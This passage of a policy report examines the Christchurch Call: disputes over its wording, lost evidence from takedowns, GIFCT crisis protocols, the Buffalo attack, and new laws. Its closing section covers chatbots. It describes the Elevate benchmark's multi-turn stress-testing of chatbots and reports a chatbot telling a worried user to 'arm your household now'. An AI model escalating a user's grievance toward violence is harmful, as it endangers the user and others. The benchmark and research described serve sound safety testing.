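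In October 2024, a year into the war in Gaza, the Advisory Network stated that governments, technology companies and others were acting inconsistently with the Call, and it urged supporters to take a stand. CPN-PREV's *Christchurch Call Advisory Network’s Public Statement Marking One Year of War* (2024) quotes the statement along with an article by Dia Kayyali, a founding co-chair of the Network. Kayyali wrote that companies supporting the Call had "helped automate the silencing and mass killing of Palestinians", and accused the United States, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google of contravening the Call's commitment to human rights. The article is probably *Christchurch Call Signatories Must Live Up To Their Commitments*, a Tech Policy Press piece on human rights in the Middle East that GiveRadar's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists for that month.

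The charge of silencing, if true, clearly falls within the Call because it concerns the removal of lawful speech. The charge about killing is less clearly covered. "Business activities" is broad enough to include selling technology to an army, but the phrase appears in a pledge about online content. A company could argue that it applies only to such content, and nobody has the authority to decide between these readings.

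### Disputes over the wording

Critics worried about the missing definition because governments often use the word "terrorist" against their opponents. EFF pointed out that two supporters, Jordan and Spain, had used anti-terrorism measures to silence speech. WITNESS (2019), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, warned that some supporter governments had applied the label to political opponents or human rights defenders. Global Partners Digital accepted that no universal definition exists and that the Call was not the place to write one, but thought the drafters could still have warned against misusing the terms to restrict legitimate speech. This seems right, since such a warning requires no agreed definition.

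Without a definition, companies rely on their own rules. *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib et al., 2019), a paper by EFF, WITNESS and the Syrian Archive, reports that American platforms take guidance from the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, although US law does not oblige them to remove those groups' content. In 2017 Facebook deleted a group that campaigned for Chechen independence, even though Facebook's training manuals specifically cleared the movement. It also removed a journalist's satirical picture of Hezbollah's leader under a rainbow flag. Facebook already had detailed rules when it made these decisions, so a definition in the Call would probably not have prevented them.

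EFF objected most strongly to upload filters, calling them "inherently inconsistent with fundamental freedoms". Global Partners Digital objected more mildly that preventing uploads always depends on automation, which can be inaccurate or opaque. No major platform published its error rate, so nobody outside the companies knows how inaccurate the automation is. Al Jaloud and colleagues note that YouTube removed 33 million videos in 2018 for all rule violations combined. An error rate of only 1% would have meant 330,000 wrongly removed videos.

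In the Call's defence, it does not require companies to use any particular technology, and users can appeal if an upload is refused. Filters also blocked most copies of the Christchurch video that Facebook removed on the first day, so the word "inherently" is hard to defend for copies of a known file. Bromell mentions a compromise that the researchers Ullmann and Tomalin proposed for hate speech, in which platforms would quarantine suspect posts instead of deleting them.

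EFF also objected that the text does not distinguish social media from internet infrastructure companies, such as internet providers and content delivery networks (which store and deliver data for other websites). To block a single video, these companies usually have to cut off the whole site, as New Zealand's internet providers did after the attack. On the day of the summit, Carter and Konstantinos Komaitis of the Internet Society warned that badly aimed regulation could damage the infrastructure everyone uses to communicate.

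New Zealand told civil society that it was aiming at social media platforms. The wording partly supports this, since the commitment on uploads refers to "social media and similar content-sharing services". But the other company commitments apply to online service providers generally, so New Zealand's assurance would have carried more weight if it had been written into the text.

Bromell considers it impossible to "eliminate" terrorist and violent extremist content online, partly because governments, companies and users with conflicting interests would all have to act together. He adds that this is no excuse for doing nothing, and recommends public education, counter-speech and work against inequality. EFF objected that deleting content without preserving it destroys evidence. Defenders of the word "eliminate" can reply that it expresses an ambition, and that the individual commitments are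 more modest. Leaders have since given other aims more prominence. AEI's *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call* describes a "creep in scope" towards protecting human rights online.

### Attack footage as evidence

To assess EFF's complaint, suppose that armed men film themselves killing prisoners, and a rights group uploads the video to document the crime. The Call would give a company several reasons to delete it. Companies promise to remove terrorist and violent extremist content immediately and permanently, to prioritise it in moderation "however identified", and to close accounts where appropriate. If another company has already added the video's hash to the shared database, software may block the upload before anyone looks at it.

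The Call does not define "terrorist and violent extremist content", so the company decides whether these commitments apply to the rights group's images. They apply if the term refers to what the images show, but not if it refers to the purpose of publishing them.

The group has some protection. Removal must be consistent with human rights and "without prejudice to law enforcement and user appeals requirements". The group can appeal, other organisations can help it, and the company has promised to address any harm to human rights that it contributes to. But the company does not have to leave the video up during the appeal or keep a copy after deleting it. Some people may also be unable to appeal. Al Jaloud and colleagues point out that people who post from conflict zones may be dead, under arrest or without access to email.

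Courts have relied on this kind of material. In a Swedish case that ended with a life sentence in February 2017, judges used Facebook and Twitter posts to establish when and where a group of Syrian rebels had captured seven soldiers, and that the rebels killed them only 41 hours later. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan accused of responsibility for 33 killings. The evidence for seven incidents came largely from videos on his own social media profiles. Moderators would have had strong grounds to remove those videos. The law-enforcement exception would help only if investigators learned of such footage before the company deleted it.

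By May 2019, more than 200,000 videos of rights violations had become unavailable on YouTube, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues, including 381 that showed airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. One of the lost videos showed Syrian government forces shelling a hospital in Tafas with patients and staff inside. The Call did not cause these losses, almost all of which came before it, and the total does not show how many videos YouTube removed as terrorist content. But it indicates how much evidence is at risk when companies remove more material faster. A company could reduce that risk by taking footage out of public view and storing a sealed copy for investigators, which the Call permits but does not require.

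## What supporters have done under the commitments, 2019 to 2026

Facebook tightened the rules for its livestreaming service on 14 May 2019, the day before supporters adopted the Call. Anyone who broke one of Facebook's most serious rules could lose access to Facebook Live for a set period, such as 30 days, after a single offence. The timing suggests that the summit sped up the change, although Facebook was already under heavy pressure after the attack. The restriction affects only people who have already broken a rule on the site, so an attacker whose account had no violations could still livestream, and one with a suspended account could use another service.

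### GIFCT becomes a separate organisation

The clearest result of the Call is the reform of GIFCT, which the companies had promised to invest in and expand. In September 2019, at the UN meeting that Ardern and Macron led, the founding companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent non-profit with its own staff, according to GIFCT's *About* page. New Zealand's foreign ministry describes the Call as the "driving impetus" for the reform. The ministry has an interest in crediting the Call, but the fact that the companies made the announcement at that meeting supports its description.

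The companies still ran the new organisation. According to GIFCT (2020), Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube kept their seats on its Operating Board, which also included at least one company from the wider membership. The chair of an advisory committee that included governments and outside experts could attend board meetings but not vote.

### The Content Incident Protocol at Halle and Glendale

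GIFCT's members also wrote a Content Incident Protocol, a procedure for alerting one another and sharing hashes while footage of an attack spreads. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* lists four conditions for using the procedure: the footage must come from a real terrorist, violent extremist or mass-violence attack, have been filmed by the attacker or an accomplice, show murder or attempted murder, and be spreading on members' services or so widely elsewhere that it will inevitably reach them. The Operating Board then decides whether to activate the protocol.

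The first activation came on 9 October 2019, after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service. In the timeline that GIFCT (2019) published, the founding companies were in contact by about 2 p.m. German time. Witnesses had described a camera on the attacker, but GIFCT learned of the video only at about 6:15 p.m., and the board activated the protocol at 7:09 p.m. That set off five steps:

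1. GIFCT alerted all its members.
2. It added hashes of the video and altered versions to the shared database under a separate label, so that members could find them quickly.
3. It alerted the German government and Europol, the EU's police agency.
4. The founding companies stayed in touch about risks and needs.
5. GIFCT set a time for giving affected governments some details.

GIFCT ended the response the following afternoon, when attempts to upload the Halle footage had fallen sharply. The companies had shared hashes for 36 visually distinct videos, compared with more than 800 after Christchurch, and GIFCT concluded that the Halle footage had done far less damage online.

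The protocol may have contributed to the lower figure, but comparing the two attacks cannot establish that it did. They drew different audiences, and Malaysiakini reported that GIFCT and the companies declined to say how many people saw the Halle footage. Halle was also a fairly mild first test, since *How NZ responds to online crises*, from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, gives it as an example of an event that called for extra monitoring, one level below a crisis.

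The second activation followed a shooting in Glendale, Arizona, on 20 May 2020. GIFCT's *Update on Glendale, AZ Shooting* (2020) reports that within about 24 hours members had added just under 1,200 hashes to the database, representing 198 visually distinct videos. A "visually distinct" video is a cluster of copies that look the same to a viewer, and it can have several hashes. The total of 198 was more than five times the Halle figure. The count rises both when uploaders edit the footage more and when companies search for it better, so the higher figure does not mean the response was worse.

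### How the three crisis protocols differ

GIFCT's procedure is one of three international protocols, along with the EU's Crisis Protocol and the Crisis Response Protocol of the Call's supporters. New Zealand led a comparison of all three in 2022, and *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (Saltman, 2022) presents the resulting paper. According to the comparison, supporters began with the Call's protocol, and GIFCT built its own from it.

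| Protocol | Who uses it | What can trigger it | What participants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Incident Protocol | GIFCT and its member companies | An attacker's or accomplice's footage of murder or attempted murder | Share hashes, and alert members and affected governments |
| EU Crisis Protocol | EU governments, Europol and companies | Content from a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack that could spread widely across borders | Share links and hashtags, refer posts to companies, and review the response together |
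| Crisis Response Protocol | Supporters of the Call | Content from a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack, assessed with the EU's risk matrix | Share information and coordinate across governments, companies and civil society |

All three protocols are voluntary. Under the EU version, governments and Europol alert companies and any affected country outside the EU, and Europol sets up a team to coordinate the response (European Commission, *The revised EU Crisis Protocol*, 2023). GIFCT's protocol excluded bystander footage, which the other two handle case by case. But it covered mass violence even without proof of a terrorist motive, which often can't be established in the first hours.

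The Call deserves much of the credit for these arrangements. None of the three existed in March 2019, and all were written in the second half of that year, after supporters had promised to develop such processes. Britain had had a domestic protocol since 2017, but in 2022 the Call's version was still the only way for most governments outside the EU to start a collective response.

It is much less clear how well the protocols work. The New Zealand-led comparison found that participants had rarely used them to start coordinated removals, and that the main benefits were better contacts and faster awareness of incidents. It called for work on better measures of success and for progress on preserving removed footage for investigators, journalists and courts. *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (Ash, 2026), by the Foundation's chief executive, calls the Crisis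 Response Protocol one of the clearest examples of the Call's approach in action, but gives no figures on its use.

### Buffalo, May 2022

On 14 May 2022 a white gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a predominantly Black part of Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. The stream lasted less than two minutes and had at most 28 viewers, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Facebook did not interrupt the 17-minute Christchurch stream. Twitch's response is the best evidence that a company has delivered on the livestreaming commitment, though it is a single case.

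Copies still reached millions of people. GIFCT activated its protocol that afternoon, and by the next evening members had added about 130 visually distinct videos and 740 images. GIFCT's review of the case, *Incident Response* (2022), acknowledges that these totals do not show how many people saw the footage. Days later, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, was still finding copies on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, all of which had access to GIFCT's hashes. ISD's *Videos of the Buffalo mass shooting remain online* (2022) records that one copy on Twitter had almost 460,000 views. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* that this was the same problem as in 2019 "despite years of promises".

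Part of the explanation is that tools GIFCT had announced the year before were not ready in May 2022. They would have let members share hashes of manifestos in PDF form and of links to terrorist material on other sites. Members therefore had no shared way to recognise a post that linked to the video on a site outside GIFCT, a problem the companies had already faced in March 2019.

According to Ofcom, the Buffalo attacker wrote in his diary that he chose Twitch partly because viewers could watch without an account, which Facebook did not allow. YouTube required a minimum number of subscribers before anyone could stream from a phone, a rule much like the one Rajwade and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Such rules can make one service less attractive to an attacker, but they protect the public only if other services adopt them too.

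According to the diary, the attacker first saw footage of the Christchurch shootings on 4chan, an anonymous message board. He copied large parts of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto. Removing remaining copies of old attack videos may therefore matter as much as responding quickly to new ones.

### Transparency reports

Companies promised regular public reports on the terrorist and violent extremist content they remove. Facebook and YouTube were already publishing removal figures before the Call. The OECD surveyed the world's 50 largest content-sharing services and found that five reported specifically on this content in 2020 and 11 in 2021. In 2022 it opened a voluntary reporting framework with common questions, which should make companies easier to compare.

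GIFCT now admits only companies that publish regular transparency reports. Its staff and partners help applicants meet this condition, and three companies produced their first report in 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). However, GIFCT asks for figures on removals in general, while the Call asks for figures on terrorist and violent extremist content, so a company could meet GIFCT's condition without keeping its promise under the Call.

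GIFCT has also become more open about its hash database, though not about the material behind the hashes. In *The Most Important Database You've Never Heard Of*, Douek criticised the large share of entries under "glorification", a category without a clear definition. She put the share at 72%. At the end of 2025 the category still accounted for about three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour. Member companies had given feedback on only 2% of all hashes. Most of that feedback agreed with the entries, but it was not an independent check.

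### Studying recommendation algorithms

Companies had promised to review algorithms that may drive users towards terrorist content. GIFCT's working groups published several papers on the subject in 2022, including a review of earlier studies and an assessment of methods for new ones. The papers count as research under the Call, but they could not replace access to the companies' own data.

In September 2022 New Zealand and the United States launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes to provide such access. Their partners were Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. With OpenMined's software, a researcher sends a question to a company's system, which runs the calculation and returns an approved answer without showing the researcher users' data. This suits the Call's algorithm commitment because it allows outside scrutiny without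 revealing the company's trade secrets.

After Musk dismissed the Twitter team involved, the remaining partners tested the method on recommendation systems at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Dailymotion. The tests mainly produced a working method of access, and did not settle whether recommendations on the largest platforms drive people towards extremist content. A company can still refuse to take part or approve only harmless questions. Of the promises the companies made in 2019, the one on algorithms has the least public evidence that they kept it.

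### Laws with deadlines

The Call asks companies to remove content immediately but sets no time limit. Under an EU regulation that has applied since June 2022, a company must remove terrorist content, or block access to it in the EU, within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. Companies that persistently fail to comply risk fines of up to 4% of global turnover.

The regulation also fills other gaps in the Call. It defines terrorist content, exempts material published for journalism, education or research, and requires companies to keep removed material for six months in case of a legal challenge or investigation. Companies that learn of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly tell the authorities.

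The European Commission proposed this law in September 2018, before the Call, so the Call did not cause it. The law would not have stopped the Christchurch stream, because the one-hour deadline starts when the company receives an order, and no user had reported the stream before it ended. The law is more useful against copies of the stream, especially on services that ignore voluntary requests.

A pledge has little effect on companies that do not join it, but a regulator can still influence them. BitChute, a video site, had not joined the Call in 2019. After footage of the Buffalo attack spread on the site, Ofcom, the British regulator, questioned whether its safety measures were effective, and BitChute agreed to improve them (Ofcom, 2023). Ofcom could do this because British law already required video sites to protect users from terrorist material.

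### More frequent activations in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, GIFCT replaced the Content Incident Protocol with a broader set of procedures. A "Perpetrator Content Incident" covers footage by an attacker or accomplice and allows members to share hashes. A "Digital Footprint Incident" applies when the attacker had a significant online presence but did not film the attack. An "Incident Advisory" is for unclear or drawn-out events.

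GIFCT has used the new procedures often. Its *Incident Response Activity* lists 14 activations in 2025 and 28 between January and 10 November 2026. The wider categories account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it. Ten of the 2026 activations concerned attackers' own footage, compared with two in 2025 and four in 2024 under the earlier categories for such material. The latest of the ten followed an attack in Kuching, Malaysia, in October. These figures suggest that attackers are filming themselves more often, despite seven years of faster responses.

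GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, covering about 408,000 distinct items. More than 90,000 of the hashes still related to Christchurch. Membership grew from 39 companies at the end of 2025 to 44 by November 2026, according to GIFCT (2026). TikTok, Snap and Anthropic joined in 2025. X, where the most-viewed copies of the Buffalo video had appeared, left the same year to concentrate on its own safety work.

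### Chatbots and the Elevate benchmark

The Foundation has recently begun working on AI, and developed a safety test for chatbots with Digital Public Square. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler of Digital Public Square and Rice, an adviser to the Foundation, cites a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, and OpenAI did not contact the local police although its safety team had recommended doing so.

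In November 2026 the Foundation presented this test, the Elevate benchmark, after trying it on 11 chatbots. Elevate covers the stage when a person is still forming a motive for violence. Most previous tests covered later stages and measured whether an AI model would help someone plan an attack, build weapons or produce propaganda.

The test has three stages. The researchers first write scenarios based on real extremist material from public sources, and experts check that they are realistic. Some of the experts have worked with people leaving extremist movements. A simulated user then talks with the chatbot over several turns, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Finally, judges score the whole conversation against a set of criteria, the most basic of which is that the chatbot should avoid escalating the user's ideology.

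In an interview with Jankowicz (2026), published in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Rice distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios the user mainly seeks information, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In "expression" scenarios the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should respond without feeding it. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges decide it has failed. Rice says the team did not require unanimity because experts disagree about where harm begins at this stage.

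That is a reasonable choice, but it means some failures depend on contested judgements. Elevate measures how chatbots treat simulated users, so a poor score would not show that a chatbot had made any real person violent. The test does not assess whether companies have met the 25 commitments, but it does score their products, which makes the Foundation's reliance on company donations more awkward than before.

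Other research suggests the risk is worth testing for. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examined general-purpose chatbots and AI companions in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user worried about crime by migrants to "arm your household now", according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*.

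The Foundation also published a report with the VOX-Pol Institute in November 2026. It compares how four groups use AI: Salafi-jihadists, the violent extreme right, violent misogynists including incels, and networks devoted to extreme violence for its own sake. According to VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026), the report argues that general tests of what a model can do are inadequate and that experts should study how particular groups use particular tools.

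The Foundation distinguishes its AI work, which it presents as a response to emerging issues, from its support for the 25 commitments. The 2019 wording supports this distinction. The commitment on uploads covers only content-sharing services, and a private conversation with a chatbot hardly fits that description. The commitment on algorithms fits better, since a chatbot could steer a user towards terrorist propaganda, but it does not clearly cover a chatbot that encourages a grievance without involving terrorist content. The commitments on terms of service and public reporting apply to online service providers in general, so OpenAI and Anthropic presumably accepted them when they joined.

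The joint commitment to cooperate with police over content that companies detect or remove is harder to apply to the Tumbler Ridge case. A company could argue that the drafters did not mean online content to include a user's private messages to a chatbot. Even if it does include them, the Call does not specify when a company should contact the police.
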